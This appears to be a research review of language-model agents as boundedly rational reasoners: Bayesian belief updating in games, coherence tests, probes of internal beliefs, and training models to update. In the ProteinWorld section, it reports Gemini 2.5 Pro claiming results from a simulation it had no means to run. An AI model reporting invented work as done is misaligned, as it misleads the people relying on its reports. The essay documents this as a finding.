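# Language models as boundedly rational agents: beliefs, prompts, changes of strategy and stated reasoning

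## What bounded rationality and belief mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one short piece (a token) at a time. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop. It receives observations as text, returns an action and receives the consequences as more text. Researchers studying these agents have borrowed much of their vocabulary from economics and psychology. They write about what an agent believes, which strategy it follows and what reasons it gives. The obvious label for an agent that does all this imperfectly is "boundedly rational", which describes a decision-maker that pursues its goals with limited information, time and computation. These terms had fairly exact meanings before researchers applied them to language models, and a model can meet the definition of one without meeting the definition of another.

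A language model playing a simple game is an example of such an agent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) gave several open models a prompt about a repeated game with one other player, "Player 1". Both players choose action A or B at the same time, and both want as many points as possible. If the model plays A, it gets 4.2 points when Player 1 plays A and 4.4 when Player 1 plays B. If the model plays B, it gets 9.6 points when Player 1 plays A and 7.9 when Player 1 plays B. The prompt then lists both moves and the model's points for each past round, and ends by asking for the next action as a single letter and nothing else. That letter is the model's only visible behaviour in the round.

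With these payoffs, B earns more whatever Player 1 does, so a player can choose by comparing the four numbers, without any opinion about Player 1. Another oddity is that, for the experiments on how models form beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues drew the earlier moves from random policies, including those the history lists under "You played". The model had never made those moves and had no memory to check them against.

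### The agent loop

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The weights don't change during a game, so anything the agent knows about a particular opponent must come from its context, the text the model receives at each call.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) describe the loop in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. A program turns the payoff table into written rules, joins the rules to the history and a question, and sends the whole text to the model. It records the answer, works out the scores, adds a line to the history and sends the longer text. After ten rounds the model has read the rules ten times, each time as if new. The models in that study (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) are long out of date, but the loop is still used. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on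 cooperation* (2026) uses the same three parts (rules, history and query) across 38 games and 826,990 decisions.

Seemingly minor choices in designing the scaffold, the program around the model, can matter a good deal, including how much history to show the model. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open reasoning model that writes at length before it answers. Games lasted thirty rounds, but the agent saw only the latest ten. An opponent that always cooperates looks identical to one that cooperates until it is betrayed, as long as nobody betrays either of them. An agent that gives its opponent's true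 type a low probability may therefore be reading its evidence correctly.

Another choice is how much the agent may write. Sobotka and colleagues allowed one letter, so any inference had to happen inside the network before the letter came out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their model to think step by step and finish with a line stating its final action. The text before that line, its reasoning trace, becomes part of its context and can shape later tokens. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), the model returns a "thought" and an "action" together. A scaffold can also carry notes forward, and the same weights with and without those notes make different agents. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), the agent's own trust ratings go back into its next prompt, for instance "trust 2/5" for a player who announced one move and made another.

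### Rational choice in a two-type game

Under the usual standard of rational choice, an agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then plays a best response to them. For example, an opponent may be either type S, which plays A with probability 0.8 in every round, or type T, which plays A with probability 0.4. The two types are equally likely at first, and the agent earns one point for matching the opponent's move and nothing otherwise. Sobotka and colleagues used a prompt of nearly this form, with probabilities of 0.28 and 0.63.

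Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

new odds for S = old odds × (probability of the move under S ÷ probability of the move under T)

Each A the opponent plays multiplies the odds for S by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each B multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. If the opponent plays A, A, B, the odds go from 1 to 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/3, so the probability of S is 4/7, or about 0.57. The probability that the next move is A is then 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4, or about 0.63.

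A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given an agent's belief about what others will do. Formally, it is the action a that maximises the sum of b(a′) × u(a, a′) over the opponent's possible moves a′, where b(a′) is the probability the agent assigns to a′ and u(a, a′) is the agent's payoff. Here A has an expected payoff of 0.63 points and B 0.37, so the agent should play A.

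The agent should keep playing A as long as the probability of S is above 0.25, the point at which the opponent's two moves are equally likely. If the opponent plays B again in round 4, the probability of S falls to 0.31 and the agent should still play A. Another B in round 5 lowers it to 0.13, and the agent should switch.

Neither type reacts to what the agent does, so the calculation is simple. Against an opponent that does react, the agent has to look beyond the current round. In the game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used, the best strategy depends on which opponent the agent believes it faces. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator earns 5. The prompt gives a 70% chance of another round each time. Defection is best against an opponent that always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and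 then copies the agent's last move, steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points over the game, while steady defection earns about 7.3.

### Simon's bounded rationality

Herbert Simon thought that no organism has what this standard requires. In his 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, he listed the requirements: knowledge of every alternative, the ability to compute what follows from each, and one consistent scale on which to compare the results. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he had proposed replacing the standard with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power an organism actually has. The phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957 in Simon's book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper.

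Simon's best-known mechanism is satisficing. Someone selling a house settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what all future buyers might pay. This price is an aspiration level, which falls when good offers are scarce and rises when they come easily. Satisficing can save a lot of effort. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he worked through two test positions with fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

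A satisficing agent for the two-type game might keep playing A as long as A would have matched at least half of the opponent's moves so far. This rule uses no types or probabilities, but it agrees with the Bayesian agent after every possible history of up to five rounds, apart from one tie. An observer therefore couldn't tell the two agents apart from their moves in a short game. They first differ after three As and three Bs, when the Bayesian agent puts the chance of another A at 0.49 and switches, while the satisficing agent keeps playing A because A would have matched exactly half of the moves.

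Simon conceded in the lecture that his early work had treated bounded rationality largely as a leftover category for whatever fell short of omniscience. The same danger is acute with language models. Calling a model boundedly rational because it makes mistakes explains nothing. The description becomes useful when it names a limit, such as a ten-round window or a one-letter answer, and a procedure for coping with it that together predict which mistakes the model will make. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, mention the related worry that without clear constraints almost anything could pass as optimal in some form. They also distinguish bounded rationality from the much stronger claim of bounded optimality, the best possible use of limited computation. Game theorists have written particular limits into formal models. In level-k reasoning, for example, each player best-responds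 to players one level below, and in quantal response, players are more likely to choose better actions but not certain to.

The limits on a language model's rationality are harder to locate than those on a person's. Simon observed that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". Similarly, the ten-round window is part of the agent but outside the network, and an engineer can quickly widen it.

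### Four ways to go wrong

An agent that misreads the record A, A, B as A, A, A gets odds of 8 and assigns type S a probability of 0.89. A model made this kind of mistake in one trace that Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined. It first wrote that its opponent had cooperated in "almost all rounds", then went back over the history several times before concluding correctly that the opponent had cooperated in every round.

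An agent can also read the moves correctly but update its belief badly. Suppose each move shifts its log odds only half as far as it should. After A, A, B its belief is 0.54 where Bayes' rule gives 0.57, a difference too small to notice. After two more Bs its belief is 0.28 when it should be 0.13, and it keeps playing A one round too long.

A model can also fail when choosing an action. In 2023, Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a game where both players wanted to match but preferred different options. GPT-4 could not coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options, and further checks showed that this was not because it couldn't predict the partner's moves. A cruder fault is a bias toward an option's label. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models put extra probability on the letter A, even when the order of the options was switched. In the two-type game, an agent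 with this bias would play A after seeing A, A, B, and its choice would look perfectly rational.

Finally, an agent can make a good choice but misstate its reasons. The satisficer could play A and then correctly calculate the odds of 4/3, even though that calculation had no part in its choice. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning identifies what actually caused the choice, and a good move is no evidence of it. The agent that misread the record and the one that updated at half strength also play A in round 4, so a researcher who looks only at scores will miss all of these faults until they happen to affect the score.

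### Stated, internal and implied beliefs

To find the faulty step, researchers need to know what the agent believed, and they measure at least three different things under that name.

A stated belief is the answer a model gives when asked what it believes. Sobotka and colleagues showed the model the same rules and history as before, then asked for Player 1's most likely policy as a set of probabilities. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the reasoning trace after each sentence, asked a multiple-choice question about the opponent's type and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. Because the question becomes part of the context, the answer may differ from whatever guides the model's behavior when it isn't asked.

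Sobotka and colleagues define a model's internal belief as the estimate of a hidden fact that a probe recovers from the network's activity. To fit a probe, which is a simple classifier, researchers run many games in which they know the hidden fact, record the activity just before the model produces its action, and train the probe to predict the fact from the recording. Sobotka and colleagues say that they do not mean belief in the philosopher's sense, and that their definition does not assume the model uses the information. Simon remarked in passing in 1955 that he could not rule out an unconscious that decides better than the conscious mind. For a language model, an ordinary experiment can compare the information in the network's activity with what the model reports.

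An implied belief is the belief that would make an action sensible. It is often very imprecise. For example, playing A in the two-type game implies only a belief that the probability of S is at least 0.25. In the game with payoffs of 4.2 and 9.6, playing B is compatible with every belief, and no belief would make playing A sensible against an opponent that does not react.

Nothing forces the three to agree. An agent could say 0.9, carry 0.57 and play B.

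### Whether the agent believes anything

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a permissive test for whether a system has beliefs. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If those predictions are reliable, the system has beliefs in the sense that Dennett thought mattered. His standard example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but a good player can by supposing that it wants to win and sees the threats. This "as if" reading of belief makes definite predictions about the two-type game. For example, if the agent is instead paid for mismatching, the same belief of 0.57 should lead it to choose B.

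The objection is that this test is too easy to pass. Simon made much the same complaint about his fellow economists, who took falling demand curves as support for utility maximisation. He cited Gary Becker's point that many decision rules, some quite irrational, would also make people buy less of a good when its price rises, because the price changes what they can afford. The satisficer that passes for a Bayesian through five rounds presents the same problem. Simon proposed observing the decision process as well as its results.

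On a functional reading, a belief is any state that is produced by evidence, combines with goals to produce action, and changes the action in the appropriate direction when it changes. A successful probe shows at most that the evidence affected the network's internal state. To show the rest, researchers have to intervene. For example, they can steer the network by adding a vector to its activity to push it towards "type S", then check whether the agent plays A more often.

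The scaffold can also supply the missing role. In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) built an agent for a number-guessing game. The agent first writes down a belief about the opponent's guess, then picks a number based on that belief and the player's profile and instructions. The written sentence functions as a belief by design, whatever happens inside the network, and the trust ratings in *When Agents Lie* nearly do the same. In such cases it seems more accurate to attribute the belief to the whole agent, including the scaffold, than to the model. Neither reading implies anything about experience.

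### Monitoring and control

Metacognition concerns the agent's own thinking, whereas everything so far has concerned the opponent. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe it as a loop of two processes: monitoring, such as judging how uncertain one is or how well a task is going, and control, such as changing strategy or shifting effort. They warn that papers on language models often use the word for any prompt that makes a model review and revise its answer, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. They also include a more demanding definition from Fleig-Goldstein, which requires the system to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task's constraints change, in a setting where carrying on as before would have made things worse.

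The two-type game shows why this differs from updating. Suppose the opponent is neither S nor T but alternates between A and B, starting with A. Each pair of moves multiplies the odds for S by 2/3. After twenty rounds, an agent that follows Bayes' rule without error is 98% sure that it faces type T, so it plays B every time and wins half its rounds. More evidence of the same kind only makes it more certain. An agent that checks its own record of predictions might notice that it is wrong every second round, drop both hypotheses and win every round from then on.

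## How closely models follow Bayes' rule

An agent can follow Bayes' rule and still be wrong about the world. The agent that faced an alternating opponent updated correctly but lost half its rounds, because neither of its hypotheses was true. Some tests of updating therefore compare a model's probabilities only with one another, while others need a correct answer that researchers can work out in advance.

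### Four tests of belief updating

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The test assumes that an agent which gives an event probability q will pay q for a ticket that is worth 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The agent's payoff is then

payoff = sum over all bets of s × (outcome − q)

where the outcome is 1 or 0, and the stake s is positive for a ticket the agent buys and negative for one it sells. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to type S and 0.5 to type T, when the opponent must be exactly one of the two. It pays 1.1 for both tickets and collects 1, so it is certain to lose 0.1. Probabilities that break the axioms of probability theory always allow some book of this kind. Passing the test is easy, though. An agent that gives 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the opponent does can't lose to a Dutch book, and it has learned nothing.

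Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, looked at the updates themselves. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they calculated

required change = ln [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed change = ln [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over many cases, between the model's changes in log odds and the changes Bayes' rule requires. In the two-type game, an A should raise the log odds for S by ln 2, or 0.69, and a B should lower them by ln 3, or 1.10. An agent that updates at half strength raises them by 0.35 and lowers them by 0.55 instead. Its coefficient is still 1, the maximum, because its changes are exactly proportional to the correct ones. The error appears only in the slope of the line through the points, which is 0.5 instead of 1.

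The martingale property rests on the idea that a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way its own forecast will move, since it ought to have moved the forecast already. Formally,

P(A in round n + 1 | first n rounds) = P(A in round n + k | first n rounds), for every k ≥ 1

A Bayesian agent satisfies this whenever the order of the observations carries no information. After A, A, B, the agent in the two-type game puts the chance of another A at 0.629. If it sees an A, its forecast for the round after that rises to 0.691, and if it sees a B, the forecast falls to 0.523. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the agent's probability for each move, is 0.629 × 0.691 + 0.371 × 0.523 = 0.629, equal to its original forecast. An agent that always answers 0.5 would also satisfy the property, so passing the test rules out one kind of incoherence but is little evidence of learning.

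KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) does need a correct answer. It measures how far an agent's probabilities q lie from the exact posterior p, meaning the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence:

KL = sum over hypotheses of p × ln (p ÷ q)

The exact posterior after A, A, B is 0.57 for S and 0.43 for T. An agent that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.36, while the half-strength updater's is below 0.003. If an agent puts all its probability on S, the divergence is infinite. This makes sense because an agent that gives T zero probability can never raise that probability by Bayes' rule, however many Bs it sees.

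### Drift and the order of evidence

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In-context learning is learning from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In their motivating example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a headache drug trial and asks a language model to generate the other 50 from them. The generated patients carry no new information about the drug, so on average they should not change the estimate of its effect. If they do, the model's own output is acting as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination.

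In the simplest experiment, each model was given 50 outcomes of what was effectively a biased coin and generated 25 or 100 more. Over 25 outcomes, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, they drifted out of that range more often. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues also found that uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as the amount of data grew. From these results, they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

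All these models are now obsolete, and a long run of generated data is a harsh test for any approximate reasoner. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate, and they kept their runs fairly short for this reason. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that a model's prediction often changes when someone shuffles the same examples, which can't happen with exact Bayesian prediction if the order is irrelevant, and they ask how much worse this makes its predictions. Suppose the right probability is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 when it reads the evidence in one order and 0.7 when it reads it in another. The average of the two answers is exactly right. Forecasts are usually scored by log loss, which is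 −log₂ of the probability the forecast gave to what then happened. Each of the two answers has an expected log loss about 0.03 bits higher than the right probability does. Chlon and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected extra loss from reading the evidence in a single order equals the extra loss of the averaged forecast plus a term for sensitivity to order, which is never negative.

The models lost little accuracy by departing from Bayes' rule in these experiments. After 256 random symbols, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the exact Bayesian forecast when there were two possible symbols and 0.039 when there were four. Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011 and 0.022. (These losses were calculated after mixing 1% of a uniform guess into the model's forecast, so that no symbol had zero probability.) The models' forecasts were also closer to Bayesian forecasts than to the frequencies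 seen so far, most clearly when the models had seen few examples.

The two groups agree that models' predictions are not exactly Bayesian but disagree about how much that matters. For an agent, the relevant loss is the one from a single ordering, because the agent sees a game's history once and doesn't benefit from averaging unless its scaffold shuffles the history and queries the model several times. If the opponent reacts to the agent's moves, shuffling would also destroy information, because a defection that follows a betrayal means something different from one that precedes it. The loss of a few hundredths of a bit was measured on strings of digits and may not carry over to a negotiation.

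### Larger models, repeated answers and poker

Imran and colleagues tested whether larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely. Their tests covered ten categories. In the novelist category, they measured how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or with William Shakespeare, before and after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured how likely the model was to produce that sentence after each author's name, and used this to calculate how much its preference between the two authors should change under Bayes' rule. The models came from five families and had at most about 14 billion parameters. All were base models, trained only to predict text.

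The coefficient rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Across all the models, it correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger models also updated in the right direction somewhat more often, about 76% of the time in the best case, compared with 64% for the smallest models. But the slope was only 0.48 even for Qwen2.5, so its beliefs moved about half as far as they should have. Imran and colleagues did not establish why, but they suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being much less likely as text than the names. If so, part of the shortfall comes from using the probability of a phrase to measure a belief.

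In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied drift in a more ordinary setting. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer staying in the context. The probabilities of the answers shifted noticeably over roughly the first five rounds and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the growing list of answers works as a summary of the model's uncertainty, because the answers vary more when the model is less confident. The drift shrank when they started the list with a few answers that the model had given independently. It shrank further when they trained the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones.

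A model can settle on a belief that is inaccurate. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, answers based on the beliefs that Kim and colleagues estimated from Llama's unseeded lists were right for 50% of questions, compared with 78% when the model was asked directly once. With five seed answers, accuracy was also 78%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07 with both seeds and the extra training, compared with 0.11 for a direct question and 0.20 with seeds alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift makes a model consistent with itself but doesn't guarantee that its confidence is justified.

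One model of the same generation had much more trouble with strategic evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, a workshop paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B play two-player poker and asked it what its opponent was holding. They compared 1,084 of its answers with two exact calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the one based only on the cards.

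The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Most poker hands are bad, so this is base-rate neglect, the failure to account for how common something is. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the updates Bayes' rule required was only about 0.06. The model revised its beliefs when the opponent acted, but by about the same amount whether or not the action was informative.

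That looks like the opposite of the sluggish updating in the coherence study, but the two experiments are very different. Imran and colleagues read probabilities from the network and used the model's own likelihoods. In poker, the model had to state its beliefs and estimate how often an opponent would bet with a good hand and with a bad one. An agent that applied Bayes' rule perfectly could still reach the wrong beliefs if those estimates were wrong.

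### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

By 2026, experiments had found some orderly updating in simple settings, but models often failed elsewhere. Few of these experiments had let the model reason at length before giving a probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested three open models with reasoning switched on and off. It also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, with and without a programming tool.

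They first tested for Dutch books, using 30 sets of related questions based on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and axiom. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would hold at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026 but an 80% chance that it would hold at least 75%, even though holding 75% means also holding 70%.

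When the questions came one after another in a single chat, Gemini's violations fell to 10% of the sets, and those of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, fell to one set in 30. The older Qwen 2.5 32B also improved markedly. In a single chat, a model can see its earlier answers, so it can easily subtract a previous answer of 50% from 100%.

The failure rate across chats is probably somewhat inflated. Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy as a failure and sampled the answers with some randomness. They also treated courts "blocking" and "striking down" a set of postal voting restrictions as the same event, though a court can suspend a rule without striking it down. Qwen arguably made no mistake when it gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down. The gap between 60% and 80% for the Donbas is harder to explain away.

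Language-model agents are vulnerable to this problem because the history in their prompts usually lists their earlier actions but not their earlier probability estimates. As far as an agent's beliefs are concerned, each round is therefore more like a separate chat than part of a continuing one.

Filbry and colleagues then studied updating over many pieces of evidence. In their version of Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions of its own. After each answer, the model judges how well each animal on a changing list of candidates fits all the answers so far. There is no agreed probability that an otter "swims", so the researchers took the likelihoods from the model's own judgments about single questions. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for an otter and 0.3 for a cat, a yes should triple the odds of otter against cat.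 The game therefore tests whether a model's overall beliefs are consistent with its separate judgments, whether or not those judgments are correct.

ProteinWorld, their other environment, has a correct answer. Each of its five worlds contains eight invented proteins with eight attributes, and six experiments that give information about the attributes. The names and numbers are new, so the model can't have read the answers in training. The prompt contains the prior, every probability distribution the model needs and the results so far, and the model has to give the probability that each protein is the hidden one. Each protein in each world is hidden in one run, which makes 40 runs of six experiments.

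Because the model also chooses which experiment to run next, bad beliefs can lead to poor experiments as well as wrong conclusions. To measure the error in the model's conclusions, the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the evidence it had collected and calculated the KL divergence between the result and the model's beliefs. To measure the effect of poor experiments, they let a Bayesian program choose its own experiments and compared the probabilities that the model and the program eventually gave to the right protein.

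Without reasoning, all five models did badly in both environments, including the 2026 models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Their beliefs diverged sharply from the exact ones after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the correct answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian program did, and the weaker models almost never found the right animal.

A smaller world with four proteins illustrates the error. One experiment measures an attribute exactly and returns −1.4657. For the protein Xylocorein, this attribute has mean −0.7836 and variance 0.4302, so the normal density at the observed value is 0.354. For Nebulase, with mean 0.9432 and variance 0.8075, the density is 0.012, and for the other two proteins it is practically zero. Because all four were equally likely before the experiment, Xylocorein's posterior probability is 0.354 ÷ (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967, and Nebulase's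 is 0.033.

Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly and dismissed the right two, but it treated evidence with odds of 29 to 1 as if the odds were less than 2 to 1, which is under a fifth of the required update on the log scale. With reasoning, it wrote out the densities step by step and gave 0.967 and 0.033.

This result was typical. With reasoning, the newer models' divergence in the simple version of ProteinWorld was close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B found the right protein as well as the Bayesian program did. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and cases where the model reached its token limit before finishing. The models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer. In Twenty Questions, reasoning greatly reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it, and Gemma 4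 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. That comparison is less well controlled, because Filbry and colleagues read non-reasoning models' probabilities from the network's output but had reasoning models write theirs down.

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another and the experiments are noisy, so no formula gives the likelihoods. The standard solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random proteins of each kind and calculating how often, on average, they would produce the observed results. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors in a small example with two experimental results. The reference column comes from the researchers' own simulation.

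| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | below 0.01 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

With reasoning but no code tool, Gemini set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but it had no means of running one and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each protein and ruled out two proteins whose correct combined probability was 42%. (This would make the divergence in that column infinite, but Filbry and colleagues replace zeros with one in a million.) When they let Gemini run Python, it wrote a correct program with a million samples per protein, and over the full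 set of runs it matched the Bayesian program. Gemma 4 31B, which had no code tool, went straight to rough approximations without claiming to have run a simulation, so not all reasoning models fake simulations.

These findings narrow the earlier conclusion that language models cannot update. Models do update badly when they must give a probability immediately, and open models still did in 2026. Agents whose scaffold allows only a single letter, like those Sobotka and colleagues studied, also have to answer immediately. The same models can often do the calculation when they can write it out, and models that can run code can handle calculations that they could not finish in writing. This is bounded rationality in a fairly strict sense, because the error comes from a limit that an experimenter can identify and remove.

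The poker result isn't overturned along with the others, however, because ProteinWorld gives the model every likelihood and leaves only the calculation. An agent in a game usually has to work out for itself why an opponent acted as it did, and reasoning at length can't guarantee a good explanation. None of these studies ran the poker test with a reasoning model, so it remains unclear how much of the failure came from arithmetic and how much from not knowing what the bets meant.

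Filbry and colleagues also questioned scaffolds that do the updating for the model. In BED-LLM, a system for playing Twenty Questions, the model estimates only how likely a yes is for a given animal and question, and a program does the rest of the calculation. Three open reasoning models did about as well when a prompt told them to do the whole procedure themselves. Filbry and colleagues still recommend that a scaffold keep a written record of the model's beliefs, because coherence was much worse across separate chats.

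### Training a model to update

Reasoning takes a lot of compute if an agent has to update its beliefs hundreds of times. An alternative is to train the model to update better. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) uses a task in which a model recommends flights to a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights and then learns which one the customer preferred. Customers differ in how much they care about departure time, duration, stops and price, with 624 possible sets of preferences. A program that starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule picks correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

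Untrained models learned little between the first round and the fifth. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy stayed at 37%, barely better than guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 45% to 51%. Human participants, tested on a subset of the customers, went from 39% to 47%. Neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to thirty rounds brought meaningful improvement. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of models assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option instead of learning what each customer prefers.

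Qiu and colleagues then trained three small open models in two ways. One set of models learned to imitate an oracle that always recommended the flight the customer wanted. The other set learned to imitate the Bayesian program, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. The wrong guesses made better lessons:

| Model | Before training | After training on the oracle | After training on the Bayesian program |
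|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

(Accuracy after five rounds.)

A plausible reason is that the oracle uses information the model can't see. In the first round, nothing in the conversation explains why the oracle picks flight 2, so the model learns to be confident without evidence. The Bayesian program bases every guess on what the customer has done so far, so a model could learn to reproduce its guesses. Training on flights also improved recommendations for hotels and for real products in an online shop, where an exact Bayesian calculation is hard even to specify.

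An agent could make such guesses without tracking the customer's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B track them. The version trained on the Bayesian program chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the oracle. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it differed from the program, it put an average probability of 52% on the program's second choice and 17% on the program's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained version.

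Using probes, Tsvilodub and colleagues found estimates of the customer's preferences in the middle layers of both trained networks. The estimates were more accurate in the model trained on the Bayesian program. When the researchers transplanted these more accurate estimates into the oracle-trained model, its agreement with the program rose, though not to the level of the Bayesian-trained model. The oracle-trained model therefore seems to have had less accurate beliefs and to have made poorer use of them.

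### When exact updating does worse

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found cases where models did worse when they followed Bayes' rule more closely, although all of the work above assumes that they should. They compared several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each update departed from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The methods that seemed to use rules of thumb often did better on the task.

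Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong. The two-type game shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent thinks that type S plays A with probability 0.8 and type T with probability 0.4, when the real figures are 0.65 and 0.55. After three As, an exact update on the agent's assumptions gives S a probability of 0.89, but the real figures give only 0.62. An agent with the same mistaken assumptions that updates at half strength arrives at 0.74, which is closer because the weaker update partly offsets the agent's overestimate of how much each move reveals.

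This makes results like those of Imran and colleagues harder to interpret. Their models all updated less than their own likelihoods required, but some of that shortfall could be useful if the likelihoods are themselves too extreme. Correcting a model's updating without checking its assumptions could also make its decisions worse. The flight task avoids this problem because the Bayesian program has the right list of possible customers, and ProteinWorld avoids it because the prompt includes the true distributions. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent has neither the right list of possibilities nor the true distributions.

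## How wording, persona and conversation move beliefs without new evidence

If a piece of text is equally likely under type S and type T, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds don't change. An agent in the two-type game should therefore give S the same probability whether its prompt calls the opponent "Player 1" or "your partner".

Suppose the agent thinks S and T equally likely, and a bystander who is right 60% of the time says that the opponent is type T. The odds for T should rise from 1 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the bystander then says it 49 more times, the odds should stay at 1.5, because he would repeat himself whether or not he was right. An agent that mistook the 50 statements for independent reports would reach odds of 1.5⁵⁰, more than 600 million to one.

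A source's reliability is evidence, while repetition, role and phrasing usually aren't. But a speaker's wording can show how sure they are, and a role can set an agent's goals, which should change its actions but not its beliefs.

### Phrasing

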